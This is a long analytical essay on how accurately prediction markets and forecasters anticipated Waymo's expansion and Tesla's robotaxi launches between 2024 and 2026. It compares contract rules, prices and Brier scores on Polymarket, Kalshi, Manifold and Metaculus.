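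Metaculus forecasters were accurate on a related question about how many states Waymo would serve. In November 2025, the page for *When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users?* (isinlor and casens, 2020) listed a forecast that Waymo's service would be open to the public in 4.22 states on 1 January 2026, with a range of 3.64 to 5.09. It was open in four: Arizona, California, Texas and Georgia. This was an easier forecast than Christiano's because the date was close and Waymo had announced most of its plans.

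A longer-range forecast on the same page may turn out too pessimistic. The median prediction of twelve forecasters was that 5% of Americans would have access to level 4 or 5 self-driving by October 2028. The 15 cities Waymo served by October 2026 have roughly 17 million residents, about 5% of the US population. Waymo doesn't cover every part of these cities, but it also serves some of their suburbs, so it may well reach 5% before 2028.

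### Las Vegas, Oakland and the users of Metaculus

Driverless taxis reached Las Vegas not long after the May 2024 deadline of the question Barnett took from a Long Bets wager. Zoox's rides there were free at first. Waymo opened a year after Zoox, and *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (Chen, 2026) described its service as initially limited to the area around the Strip. By 2 December 2026, Uber passengers could also get a driverless car from a third company, Motional, according to *Uber, Motional Launch Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Focal News, 2026).

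The crowd's final forecast of 1% deserves little credit, because it was already obvious in May 2024 that the city had no such service. Metaculus reran the question with a deadline of 28 May 2029. At some point after Zoox had opened, 30 forecasters put the chance of a Yes at 85%. That was too low if a public taxi service is enough for a Yes. The forecasters may have allowed for a stricter reading of "commercially available", which could require paid rides or coverage of more of the city.

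Forecasters on Metaculus correctly doubted that a robotaxi would be available from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour by 1 January 2024. California's regulator did not approve Waymo's expansion across the wider Bay Area until mid-August 2026, more than two and a half years later. Hubbard noted that Alameda County, which contains Oakland, first appeared in Waymo's reported service area in the filing for that quarter. Waymo said it would expand gradually.

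The question by isinlor and casens is harder to compare with events. It opened in September 2020, just before Waymo opened its Phoenix service to everyone. In November 2025, the median forecasts from 198 forecasters were still 10 October 2026 for a taxi from any company, 29 October 2026 for one from Waymo and 3 June 2027 for one from Tesla. Since anyone in Phoenix could already hail a Waymo, forecasters evidently thought the question required much more than a service in one city. The first two dates fell within weeks of Waymo's opening to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, but the number of cities alone isn't enough to tell whether the question's condition has been met.

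### Rides and cars

Waymo's forecasts of its ridership look less accurate than outsiders' forecasts of where it would expand. Waymo gave over 14 million rides in 2025, and its *2025 year in review* (2025) stated that it was on a path to a million a week by the end of 2026. In February 2026, when Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week, its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, predicted more than a million paid weekly rides in the US by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

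The figures for California, Waymo's largest market, suggest that Waymo will miss the target of a million weekly rides. By Hubbard's calculation, weekly rides in California peaked at 330,400 in April, fell to about 288,000 in July and August, and recovered to 357,000 in September. The summer dip coincided with a pause in freeway driving that lasted more than two months. If California supplied about 330,000 of the 500,000 national rides in spring, the other cities supplied 170,000. With California at its September level, they would have to supply about 640,000 to meet the target, nearly four times as many. The new cities will have added rides, but probably not enough.

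More cars don't guarantee more rides. In the third quarter, Waymo drove 18% more miles in California than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. It drove almost half of those miles without a passenger.

Waymo's plan for 2026 was looser. Claims Journal reported that the company would expand testing and launch new commercial services across 20 cities in the US and abroad, so a city with only test cars might count toward the 20. Between February's announcement and the end of October, Waymo opened nine areas. Nashville and Las Vegas opened as planned, but Washington and Detroit, which it had also expected to open that year, were not yet among its 15 cities. Its first overseas services, in London and Tokyo, had not yet opened either.

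Outside forecasters could be just as hopeful about volume. At the end of 2024, Rob Toews correctly predicted in Forbes that Waymo would soon open in Austin, Atlanta and Miami, and Zoox in Las Vegas. He also predicted that robotaxis would have at least 10% of the ride-hailing market in five major US cities by the end of 2025. They already had 22% in San Francisco. In September 2025, traders on Manifold's *Robotaxi services will win double-digit market share in ride-hailing* gave his prediction a 17% chance. One pointed out that it seemed to require more than 10% in each of Waymo's five main markets, two of which were only months old.

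Manifold traders were bolder about 2030. In August 2025, in Manifold's *Will autonomous driving rideshares exceed human-driven rideshares by the start of 2030*, they gave a 57% chance that driverless ride-hailing would exceed the human-driven kind in the US by then. Supporters compared robotaxis with Uber, which started in 2010 and had helped ride-hailing overtake taxis by 2015. A sceptic pointed out that Uber's drivers brought their own cars, whereas a robotaxi company has to buy, clean and repair its fleet. He estimated that driverless companies would need about 250,000 cars to provide half of all rides.

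Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Semafor's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). Even if it succeeds, reaching the sceptic's figure would require a further twelvefold increase in two years. His estimate is rough, and other companies could supply many of the cars. Still, 57% looks too high unless another company expands much faster than Waymo has.

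### Carmack and Atwood on level 5

John Carmack bet Jeff Atwood that level 5 cars will be commercially available in major cities by the same deadline, 1 January 2030. That condition is much harder to meet. Waymo's service is level 4, so it operates only within chosen areas, and the company can suspend service on a whole type of road, as it did on freeways in 2026. Expanding that service to all of the 50 largest US cities would not be enough for Carmack to win.

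Progress in level 4 service is easy to confuse with progress to level 5. According to a summary written by ChatGPT and posted on Atwood's discussion site, codinghorror, in June 2025, Atwood was more likely to win, but momentum might swing to Carmack if, by 2027, driverless services were spreading to more cities and coping with bad weather. Waymo has since tripled its number of cities, and its first winter of public service in Denver will test it in snow. Serving more cities and coping with snow would make for a better level 4 service, but a level 5 car would also have to handle a mountain road that no company had mapped, in any weather that a human could drive in.

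The words "in major cities" are somewhat ambiguous. They most naturally describe where people must be able to get a ride in a level 5 car. If Carmack and Atwood meant where the car must be able to drive, a service like Waymo's could come close to qualifying, and Carmack would have a far better chance of winning.

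## Tesla's Austin launch and the contracts of 2025

In January 2025 Elon Musk announced that Tesla would start a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June, using cars that needed no supervision. At the time Tesla sold only supervised driving, so traders were betting on a large technical advance by a definite date. Tesla roughly kept the date, so the contracts' outcomes depended mostly on what kind of service it had started. Two Polymarket contracts on the service had the same deadline but opposite results.

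### A dozen cars and an invitation list

Tesla said on its spring earnings call that it planned to start with 10 to 20 cars. In April, a reader of AGI Friday predicted a tiny launch that would still let the company claim victory, which turned out to be one of the better forecasts of the year. On 11 June, Hetzner (2025) reported in *Tesla bulls have been waiting years for this day* that Musk had named 22 June as a tentative launch date and had called the company "super paranoid about safety".

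Tesla's Austin service did open on 22 June, as Condon (2025) reported in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*. AP's *Would you hail a 'robotaxi'?* (2025) put the fleet at 10 or 12 cars. Only invited riders could use the service, and many of them were Tesla enthusiasts with large online followings. The cars were modified Model Ys with no one in the driver's seat and a safety monitor in the front passenger seat who could stop the car.

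The cars still needed their monitors. On the first day, a car entered an intersection in a left-turn lane, hesitated, swerved into an empty lane meant for oncoming traffic and crossed a double yellow line to get back. US safety regulators began looking into this and other first-day incidents, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by DSHR's Blog (2025). In mid-July a rider described a 42-minute trip as almost perfect, except that the monitor had to intervene at a railway crossing, in a post reproduced by Fortune (2025). In another July incident, a car stopped at the roadside and would not move. The monitor asked for a remote operator, who drove it across the road, up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour, according to AGI Friday's *Teslapologetics* (2026).

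### Musk's "money-making opportunity"

Polymarket's contract on whether Tesla would launch "a driverless Robotaxi service before July" had looser rules than its title suggests. A member of the general public had to be able to summon and ride in a Tesla that no human, on board or remote, was actively controlling. An employee could ride along for emergencies, but not in a position to take control, such as the driver's seat. But a service open only to employees or invited testers did not count, and neither did a car that drove itself from the factory to its buyer, which Tesla demonstrated on 27 June.

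In the second half of June, the contract stood at 14%, and Musk called it a "money-making opportunity". Electrek's *Elon Musk said to bet on Tesla delivering Robotaxi in June* reported that traders had exchanged less than $500,000 on it until then. By 30 June, the total was over $7 million.

Anyone who believed Musk could expect a 14-cent Yes share to pay a dollar within two weeks. Musk was also the one person who could make the contract pay, by opening the service to everyone in Austin, but other traders were still willing to sell Yes shares cheaply to his followers. *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week* (Hetzner, 2025) described an account that had bought 420,000 Yes shares at an average of about 12 cents, a stake of roughly $50,400 for a possible profit of $369,600. If the true chance was 14%, the shares were worth $58,800 when the account bought them, so the bet was slightly favourable.

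The launch lowered the price because it showed that only invited riders could use the service. On the morning of 30 June, the contract was at 2%. Hetzner calculated that the account would have lost 86% of its stake by selling then, leaving about $7,000. Electrek also found a trader who had lost $50,000, very likely the same one. Another had lost $28,000 and was betting a further $27,000 on a launch by the end of July.

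The contract resolved No. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records, shows 3,832 traders and a final volume of $18 million, while Accrue's *Will Tesla launch a driverless Robotaxi service before July?* gives $11.9 million. The two sites probably count volume differently. Some of the trading after the morning of 30 June is also weak evidence of what traders believed. In one late trade, a buyer paid $120 for almost 120,000 Yes shares at a tenth of a cent each, and the buyer on the other side paid nearly $120,000 for the same number of No shares.

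The 14% was not an overestimate. Events with that probability should fail to happen about six times in seven, and the forecast has a Brier score of 0.02. Tesla had cars on the road eight days before the deadline and needed only to drop its invitation list, so Yes was a real possibility. Musk was mistaken, and so were the people who took his comment as a reason to buy without comparing the rules with Tesla's plans.

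### The same rules pay out in September

Polymarket also listed contracts with later deadlines under the same rules, and others on unsupervised driving and on California. The table gives Struct's totals as of June 2026.

| Event | Deadline in 2025 | Volume | Traders | Final trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless service | 30 June | $18 million | 3,832 | No |
| Driverless service | 31 July | $2 million | 1,566 | No |
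| Driverless service | 31 August | $457,000 | 455 | No |
| Driverless service | 31 October | $12 million | 1,081 | Yes |
| Driverless service | 31 December | $2 million | 1,569 | Yes |
| Unsupervised driving | 31 October | $185,000 | 2,084 | No |
| Unsupervised driving | 31 December | $1 million | 2,255 | No |
| Self-driving taxi service in California | 31 December | $2 million | 1,929 | No |

On 30 June Hetzner put the odds of a July launch at less than one in three, and Electrek gave 21%. The last July trades that Struct shows were at 99.9 cents for No, and it shows the August contract ending the same way. A 21% forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 when the outcome is No, so the July price was not badly wrong either.

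In early September, Tesla stopped limiting the service to people it had picked. A trader on Manifold noted on 4 September that anyone now seemed able to get access. Within weeks, buyers were paying 99.9 cents for Yes on both the October and December contracts, according to Struct. Trading on both stopped at that price well before their deadlines, so they almost certainly resolved Yes early.

An employee still rode in every car as a monitor when the contracts paid in September, which suggests that the invitation list was what had kept the June launch from qualifying. Electrek had given the monitor's kill switch as its first reason and the invitation list as its second. Hetzner had named only the invitation rule.

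The timing was odd, because Tesla was increasing its supervision of some rides that month. A new Texas law on self-driving cars took effect on 1 September, and Tesla began putting the monitor in the driver's seat for highway trips and for some trips in bad weather. Polymarket's rules excluded cars with a safety driver behind the wheel, but trips on city streets in good weather still had an empty driver's seat, which was presumably enough to satisfy them.

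Electrek had told its readers they would do better to bet against any date Musk gives for self-driving. Anyone who did so on the October or December contract would have lost their whole stake. These two results are evidence against the idea that traders who expected a Tesla service in 2025 were simply gullible. They are much weaker evidence that the technology arrived on time, because the contracts paid out on a service in which an employee watched every ride.

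The October contract's $12 million also overstates traders' interest in the question. In one of the final trades, someone paid $100 for 100,000 No shares, and two other traders paid $99,900 for the matching Yes shares, to make $100 between them. At those prices, a Yes buyer is mostly earning a little interest while waiting for the payout.

### Unsupervised driving at 59%

The largest clear miss was on Polymarket's contract for Tesla's "unsupervised" driving by the end of 2025. It had the same conditions as the market that Polymarket opened in December for 2026. Tesla had to offer the feature broadly, and rides with a monitor who had a kill switch did not count.

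On 30 June, eight days after the launch with monitors, the contract was still at 59%. It resolved No, according to Struct's record of the final trades, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.35. A No share bought on 30 June cost 41 cents and paid a dollar.

Traders could cite Musk's statements. On the day of that 59% price, he said Tesla would probably have at least three robotaxis for each supervisor "within a month or two". On the July earnings call, he said autonomous ride-hailing would probably reach about half the US population by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). In September, after the first of these dates had passed, he expected the monitors to be gone by the end of the year.

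Molla's *After Tesla earnings, prediction markets think unsupervised FSD is less likely* reports that the price fell after Tesla's October earnings call to its lowest point since the contract opened in May. Musk had said on the call that the company now had "clarity" about achieving unsupervised driving. Former leaders of Tesla's self-driving work also doubted that it would achieve this that year. Molla dates the end of the high prices to late June, when traders saw someone in the passenger seat. But the price was 59% a week later, which shows that many traders still expected Tesla to remove the monitors within six months.

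Traders were wrong by only a few weeks about the first rides without a monitor, which Tesla began giving to some customers on about January 22, 2026. Even if those rides had come sooner, a handful of them would not have met the test of broad access. The 59% forecast was too high mainly because traders expected a small demonstration to turn quickly into a service open to the public.

Two contracts with the same October deadline show how much the wording mattered. The one on a driverless service ended at Yes, while the one on unsupervised driving ended at No, according to Struct's record. Both outcomes fit the rules, because the first contract allowed a human "monitoring for emergency intervention" and the second excluded any service in which a human had to "remain ready to intervene at any moment". Someone watching the road with a finger on a stop button fits both descriptions, so the same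 service could qualify under the first contract but not the second.

Hetzner praised prediction markets because nobody can change the terms once they are fixed. Nobody changed them in this case, but there were two different sets of terms on the same subject. A headline that traders gave Tesla "a 59% chance of self-driving this year" would have hidden the difference, and so would a later headline that the traders had been proved right or wrong.

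### California, where more driving counted for less

Polymarket's 2025 California contract required a taxi service open to the general public that ran "without a human driver actively controlling the vehicle". Its rules did not mention who could sit where. On 9 July, Musk said Tesla was waiting for regulators and expected to launch in the Bay Area "in a month or two".

Tesla did start carrying passengers in the Bay Area, with an employee in the driver's seat, and this service grew larger than the one in Austin. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of self-driving software, said in October that its cars had driven over a million miles there. Tesla's year-end report listed about 650,000 robotaxi miles, apparently all in Austin.

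The final trades on Struct are at 99.9 cents for No. A literal reading could have supported Yes, because no human is "actively controlling" the car if the software steers and brakes while the employee only watches. But a car with an employee behind the wheel was evidently too far from what people meant by a self-driving taxi. A Tesla filing of 13 February 2026 supports that verdict. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), the company told California's regulator that its service relied on human drivers in the cars and on remote operators, and argued that these layers of supervision made it more reliable than Waymo's.

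Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, had expected this. He disclosed in June that he had bet on the California contract because the state requires a lot of testing before a company can deploy such cars. He thought success that year was unlikely but not impossible.

In May, Good Judgment Open (2025) asked forecasters in how many metropolitan areas Tesla would run a paid ride-hailing service with its autonomous vehicles. Whether the service used a safety driver was "immaterial", so it made no difference where the employee sat. A paid Bay Area service could therefore count as much as one in Austin, and a forecaster could have been right about two cities on Good Judgment Open but lost money on California at Polymarket.

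### Which "Robotaxi" did Kalshi mean?

Kalshi's contract on a Tesla robotaxi "released to public" before 2026 had the highest prices. It stood at 68% around August 2025, with 505,487 contracts traded since it opened in April 2024, according to Barchart. A few weeks later, Quiver Quantitative reported a price of 80% and a volume of 716,625. The price rose around the time Tesla opened its Austin service to everyone, which suggests that traders expected the opening to count as a public release.

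A copy of Kalshi's page for the contract gives a case for each side but shows no settlement, so the contract should not be counted as a success or a failure for the traders. If it settled Yes, the 80% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.04, and the price would have been, if anything, too low. The score would be 0.64 if it settled No, the worst of any 2025 price discussed here.

There is a good argument for Yes. According to Barchart's one-line summary of the rule, Tesla only had to release its robotaxi service to the public. Polymarket's rules for a driverless service were stricter, and its contracts with October and December deadlines still paid Yes.

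The argument for No depends on what the word "Robotaxi" meant when the contract opened. In spring 2024, it could also mean a new car Tesla was planning. The case for Yes on Kalshi's page quotes an April 2024 article about when *production* of the Robotaxi might start, and suggests late 2025. By June 2025, Tesla was using the name for a ride service with Model Ys. The purpose-built car, the Cybercab, went into low-volume production only in April 2026, as Molla reported. If the contract was about that car, Tesla had not released it by the deadline.

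The rule, as Barchart gives it, more naturally refers to the service, and traders seem to have read it that way. Yes was therefore probably the correct outcome. At the least, the contract should not serve as an example of traders being carried away by Musk.

### Manifold's stricter judges

Several creators of Manifold markets had to decide within days of the launch whether a car with a safety monitor counted as driverless. The creator of *Will Tesla have driverless ride-hailing in the US by end of year?* (2025) was the firmest. For a YES resolution, Tesla had to give at least 10,000 genuine rides by the end of 2025 and still be operating then. The creator had written in February that rides requiring a human to be present would not count, and confirmed on 27 June that this excluded any ride with an observer in the car.

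The target of 10,000 rides was plausible. One trader estimated that Tesla had 35 cars and that each might give one ride an hour for ten hours a day. At that rate, Tesla would give 350 rides a day and reach 10,000 in just under a month, so it could have removed the monitors as late as the end of November and still met the target. Tesla didn't remove them, and the market, which had 129 traders, resolved No on 19 January 2026.

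Before that, one trader had declined to take part because the creator planned to estimate the number of rides himself if Tesla published no good figures. The trader wanted a named source, even a flawed one, so that people who disagreed about Tesla could still agree on who had won. The creator replied that a rule based on official statements could produce a No even if everyone believed Tesla had succeeded. Nobody ended up needing an estimate, because the number of qualifying rides was zero or close to it.

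A second market, *When will Tesla launch unsupervised full self driving?* (Bayesian, 2025), offered eleven deadlines from September 2025 to July 2026. Its conditions were almost identical to Polymarket's for unsupervised driving. Traders asked what "broadly accessible" meant and whether a service confined to one area qualified. One trader expected Tesla to keep its mix of remote staff and software secret, and wanted a rule based on what a passenger could see. The creator was unwilling to do the work of clarifying the rules, and on 31 August voided every deadline and returned the bets.

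Polymarket kept nearly the same wording, and its rules were just as ambiguous, but only Bayesian's market closed because of the ambiguity. Polymarket settled its 2025 contracts without much trouble because Tesla gave the public no rides without a monitor that year, so the site never had to answer the difficult questions about remote staff and broad access.

Traders did well on Manifold's *Will Tesla have more fully autonomous rides in 2025 than Waymo?*, which they priced between about 7% and 17% early in 2025. Waymo gave over 14 million rides that year, so the answer would have been No even if every Tesla ride with a monitor had counted. Those prices earn Brier scores of 0.03 or less.

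### Daniel Reeves and the level 4 question

Daniel Reeves, who writes AGI Friday, ran the market that examined the safety monitors most closely. In April 2025 he had publicly predicted that Tesla would not launch level 4 robotaxis in Austin by the end of August, and he expected no launch at all. When Tesla did launch, he accepted that his credibility had suffered. He was therefore judging a market on a prediction he had staked his reputation on, though he promised to explain his reasoning and resolve the market fairly.

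An early copy of Manifold's *Will Tesla launch level 4 robotaxis this summer?* (2025) shows a price of 14% and only 18 traders. The market's rules covered remote driving and a backup driver in the driver's seat, but not an employee in the passenger seat, which nobody had thought of. After the launch and the factory delivery in late June, the price was around 55%. It was 50% in mid-July, with 112 traders. Another copy from Manifold shows that it had dropped to 4% by October. In December it was back at 10%, with 234 traders.

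Reeves's market rose while Polymarket's "before July" contract was collapsing. Under his rules, Tesla had until the end of August and needed only ten riders from the public whom it had not picked, so the invitation list was a smaller problem. He later ruled that Tesla had met the public-access condition, so the remaining question was whether the cars were at level 4.

One trader argued for Yes using the SAE standard. A level 3 car must be able to ask a person to take over, but Tesla's monitor sat in the passenger seat and could not take over the steering. The trader concluded that the car must be above level 3 and, since the standard does not allow fractional levels, at level 4. The trader considered the monitor an extra precaution that cost Tesla almost nothing while it had a dozen cars, and cited the delivery of 27 June, when a Model Y drove from the factory to its buyer with nobody inside,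 as proof that the monitors were unnecessary.

**The case for No.** Reeves replied that the same logic could put the car at level 2, because at level 3 a person can stop watching the road and the monitor perhaps could not. He cared whether the monitor had to watch all the time with a finger on an emergency brake, even if the monitor never used it. If the car would have hit a child who ran into the road, the brake was necessary, even if no child ran out that summer.

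Reeves's point about safety is stronger. The seating plan shows that Tesla's service did not fit neatly into the SAE levels, but not that the car was safe without the monitor. A Level 4 car must handle any failure by itself, and supervised trips provide evidence of that only slowly. Reeves put the human rate at one non-fatal crash every half a million miles. A car with that crash rate has an 82% chance of driving its first 100,000 miles without a crash, and a car that crashes five times as often has a 37% chance. A clean record over that distance favours the safer car by only about 2.2 to 1.

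The single factory delivery was even weaker evidence. Reeves noticed that Musk had denied only that remote operators were "in control" during the trip, so someone could have been watching with a remote stop button. Another trader, Markos Giannopoulos, objected that real-time remote driving would require software that Tesla had never been known to put in its production cars. That was a fair objection to remote driving, but a weaker one to a simple stop command. Seven months later, as Reeves pointed out in AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?*, Tesla had still not made a second such delivery to a customer, which is what one would expect if the first was a demonstration.

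Giannopoulos was right about other things. In its year-end report, Tesla said it began testing "driverless" robotaxis in December 2025, and Reeves took this as a sign that the summer rides had not been driverless. Giannopoulos answered that Tesla meant cars without an employee inside, and that since June it had been reporting its crashes to federal regulators as those of an automated driving system. Reeves accepted several of his corrections, including one on Tesla's mileage. But Tesla's classification of the cars in its reports doesn't settle whether they still needed the employee inside.

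Supporters of Tesla also accused Reeves of a double standard, since Waymo has remote staff too. He answered that Waymo publishes its safety data and has described its remote assistance in detail to California's regulators, while Tesla had avoided applying for permits in places that require this disclosure. He also disclosed that he has friends at Waymo and went to graduate school with one of its chief executives. The difference in disclosure is real regardless of his connections, but it justifies doubt about Tesla's cars more than it justifies a firm No.

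### Waiting for hindsight

Reeves decided to leave the market open after August. He expected Tesla's service to grow quickly and the truth to come out if the company could have removed the monitors that summer and was just being careful. If the launch was closer to a controlled demonstration, he expected the service to stay small. He would rule out a Yes if the monitors were still there a year after the launch, and presume a No if Tesla had not been open about remote operation and interventions by 22 June 2026.

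This gave Tesla a fair chance to prove its case, but it also changed what traders were betting on. Someone who bought Yes in July was betting on the state of the software in August and, increasingly, on how fast Tesla would expand over the following year. In November Reeves tentatively proposed that a Yes should require roughly exponential growth in miles driven with no one in the driver's seat. But a company can have a level 4 car and still expand slowly, as Waymo did for years, so slow growth alone should not have been enough for a No.

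Musk gave better evidence on 6 November 2025, when he said that Tesla had solved autonomy or was "within a few months of having unsupervised autonomy solved". Reeves read this as an admission that the cars had not been at level 4 in August. The Verge's *Is it even worth mentioning* (2026) reported that, at the turn of the year, employees with access to a kill switch still supervised the service in Austin and San Francisco, and that it was still not available to everyone who wanted it. Polymarket's early Yes had relied on a looser interpretation of public access.

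In January 2026 Reeves explained that a button telling the car to stop when safe would be compatible with level 4, because the car would remain in control until it stopped, but a button for preventing an imminent crash would not. The July intervention at the railway crossing looks more like use of the second kind of button, though one rider's description is weak evidence.

Reeves became less suspicious that Tesla was supervising its robotaxis remotely. Tesla told Senator Markey's office in 2026 that nobody monitored them remotely in real time, and Reeves doubted that the company would lie to a senator. He also thought that the operator who had driven into a fence was too inept to have been secretly guiding the fleet. By May 2026 he believed that Tesla's newest software was effectively between levels 3 and 4, with large caveats. He had changed his mind considerably, but about later software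 than the cars had used in August 2025, and the question of the monitor's brake remained unanswered.

In spring 2026 the Manifold market, by then called *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025), was still open at 9%, with 245 traders. Reeves said it could now resolve Yes only if Tesla turned out not to have used kill switches or remote supervision, its crash record was no worse than that of human drivers, the service grew exponentially, and the hardware and software were much the same as on 31 August. He and Giannopoulos had agreed that Reeves could resolve the market No on 22 June if nothing changed.

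By then, Tesla had removed the monitors from its Austin cars, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Turns 1. Here’s How Far It’s Actually Come* (2026), so the market could no longer resolve No on the grounds that the cars still had them a year later. But the cars running without monitors in June 2026 may be much better than those that needed them the previous summer, and Musk's own statement in November places the breakthrough after the deadline. The market should therefore resolve No under Reeves's rules. The mid-July price of 50% would then earn a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.02 for the 14% that a much smaller group of traders had given before the launch.

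## Tesla contracts in 2026, after the first driverless rides

In 2026 Tesla's cars began carrying customers with no employee aboard. After that, the contracts depended less on what a safety monitor was doing than on how many driverless cars Tesla ran and where.

### From a few cars to several hundred

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides without safety monitors in Austin on 22 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) quoted Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, saying that "a few" of the fleet's cars were running without monitors. Tesla later told Senator Markey's office that nobody monitored its robotaxis remotely in real time, which would make the rides driverless.

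Tesla told investors in January that it would open in seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June: Dallas, Houston, Miami, Tampa, Orlando, Las Vegas and Phoenix. Kirkham and Sriram reported this target in *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, published by Reuters in July.

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston in April with very few cars. That spring, 12 of the 40 cars in Austin ran without a monitor, as did two each in Dallas and Houston, according to Molla's *Elon Musk expects Tesla Robotaxis to be “widespread” in the US*. Tesla had more than 500 other cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, all with a driver. So about 3% of its robotaxis were carrying people with no employee aboard. Musk nevertheless told a conference in Tel Aviv that such cars would "probably" be widespread in the US by the end of the year.

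Tesla missed its June target, opening in at most three of the seven areas by the end of the month. It added Tampa and Orlando on 21 July, the day before its earnings call, but had still not opened in Phoenix or Las Vegas. In Houston and the three Florida cities, the service covered only quieter neighbourhoods outside the centre. When Reuters tried it in Dallas and Houston soon after the launches there, waits were long and sometimes no car was available.

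On the July call, Tesla said paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles. Of those, 380,000 miles, or 15%, were without a monitor in the car. An analyst asked why the fleet was still "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds". One executive answered that regulations differ from city to city, and the finance chief wanted to sort out operational "kinks" with a small fleet first. Tesla was now expanding city by city, although before the Austin launch Musk had contrasted Waymo's city-by-city approach with Tesla's technology, which he called a general solution that works anywhere.

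Tesla's shares were down 9.8% the next day, cutting the company's value by more than $140 billion. But Tesla had also missed analysts' earnings-per-share forecasts by 39%, according to Phillips's *Tesla Just Put Driverless Cybercabs on Austin Streets* (2026), so the robotaxi news was probably only part of the reason.

Elluswamy said on the call that there had been "zero notable incidents" in the 380,000 miles. Daniel Reeves estimates that human drivers have one non-fatal crash every half a million miles. At that rate, a car would have a 47% chance of covering 380,000 miles without a crash. The chance would be 22% for a car that crashes twice as often and 2% for one that crashes five times as often. If "notable" includes every crash, the record is good evidence that the cars were not five times as dangerous as human drivers, but much weaker evidence that they were as safe. The cars were also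 driving mostly in places that Tesla had chosen.

Elluswamy insisted that growth in miles was "literally exponential" and still in its early part. Events over the next four months supported this claim, which had sounded like an excuse in July. In early September, Tesla began carrying paying riders in Austin in the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla drove more miles in Austin than Waymo in one week of October, according to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026).

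Hale reported in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) that Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in the state by late November, 285 of them in a single day. Riders had logged 518 of them. That figure is the better guide to the size of the working fleet, since a registered car may not yet be in service. It is still at least five times the size of the fleet that the analyst complained about in July.

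The service was still far from widespread. Waymo drove seven times as many miles a week nationally in October, by Lambert's count. On 2 December, the Cybercab was operating only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on 10 December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla didn't explain whether the 10 million miles include supervised rides or testing, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 380,000 from July.

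### A first fare and an early payout

The table lists the main Tesla contracts with 2026 deadlines. For those without a recorded settlement, the last column gives the facts relevant to the outcome.

| Event | Platform | Deadline in 2026 | Prices for Yes | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fare with no employee aboard | Manifold | 31 December | – | Resolved Yes on 28 January |
| Driverless taxi service, monitor allowed | Polymarket | 30 June | 99.9% around September 2025 | Trading ended at Yes in 2025 |
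| Unsupervised driving | Polymarket | 31 March | 29% on 12 January, 53% later that month | Deadline passed; a few cars in one city |
| Unsupervised driving | Polymarket | 30 June | 44% on 12 January, 71% later that month | Deadline passed; dozens of cars in several cities |
| Robotaxis in California | Polymarket | 30 June | 17% in April, 13% on 13 May, about 5% in mid-June | Deadline passed; cars still had drivers |
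| Robotaxis in Florida | Kalshi | 31 December | Above 50% in June | Conditions apparently met by July |
| Robotaxis in Nevada and in Arizona | Kalshi | 31 December | Above 50% in June | No service in either state by late July |

The January rides settled the Manifold market *Will Tesla's first robotaxi fare be sold by the end of 2026?* Tesla had to sell only one ride, in a car that drove to the customer empty and had no employee in it. A remotely driven car would technically have counted. The creator asked for a second source, got one, and resolved the market Yes six days after the rides began.

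Some of the 93 traders had wrongly doubted that it would happen. The five most successful traders made 9,821 mana between them, presumably mostly from people who had bet on No. One enthusiastic trader on the Yes side had expected unsupervised driving by July 2025, give or take four months, but Tesla's first customer rides without a monitor came almost two months after the end of that range.

The same trader later cited a fleet of "well over 500 vehicles" in Austin and the Bay Area as a sign of how fast Tesla was growing. Another trader pointed out that Tesla lacked the permits to give driverless rides in San Francisco. The correction mattered because nearly all of those cars were in the Bay Area.

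Polymarket's contract on a driverless taxi service by 30 June 2026 was effectively decided before 2026 began. It had the same rules as the 2025 contracts on this event, and the last trades Struct shows, from around September 2025, were at 99.9 cents for Yes. It therefore almost certainly resolved Yes when the October and December 2025 contracts did, based on a service that had an employee in every car. It drew 174 traders and $182,000, but it doesn't show how well people forecast the driverless rides of 2026.

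### Unsupervised driving by March or June

Polymarket's contracts on "unsupervised" driving ruled out monitors, so the January rides were the first that could count. Prices rose sharply around that time. On 12 January, the March contract was at 29% and the June contract at 44%. *Tesla Unsupervised FSD Launch Timeline Forecast*, an AI-written trading report, puts them at 53% and 71%. The report is undated but gives the March deadline as ten weeks away, so its prices are probably from within a few days of the first rides, either before or after.

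The odds of Yes roughly tripled on both contracts. Traders had not simply moved a spring launch forward to the winter, because they also became more hopeful about the second quarter. The chance of a launch between April and June if none came by March was

(0.71 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.18 / 0.47 ≈ 0.38

or 38%, up from 21% on 12 January.

The trading report recommended betting against March, which it gave a 34.3% chance, and for June, which it gave 78.8%. These numbers deserve little weight because the report simulated the six experts it quotes and calculated each probability as a weighted average of four scores, for things such as regulation and Musk's credibility. It also misread the contract. Its panel mostly assumed that Tesla would have to release the software to ordinary customers across North America, but Polymarket's rules also accept a robotaxi service open to the public.

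The difficult condition was that the service had to be "broadly accessible". On 31 March, Tesla was running cars without a monitor only in Austin, and even later that spring they made up just 12 of its 40 cars there. If all the cars were equally busy, about three rides in ten would have been in one of them. Supporters of Yes could argue that anyone could book a Tesla in Austin, and that some of the cars that came had no employee inside. But a No on the March contract would still be consistent with the rules, even though Tesla had been carrying customers without a monitor for more than two months.

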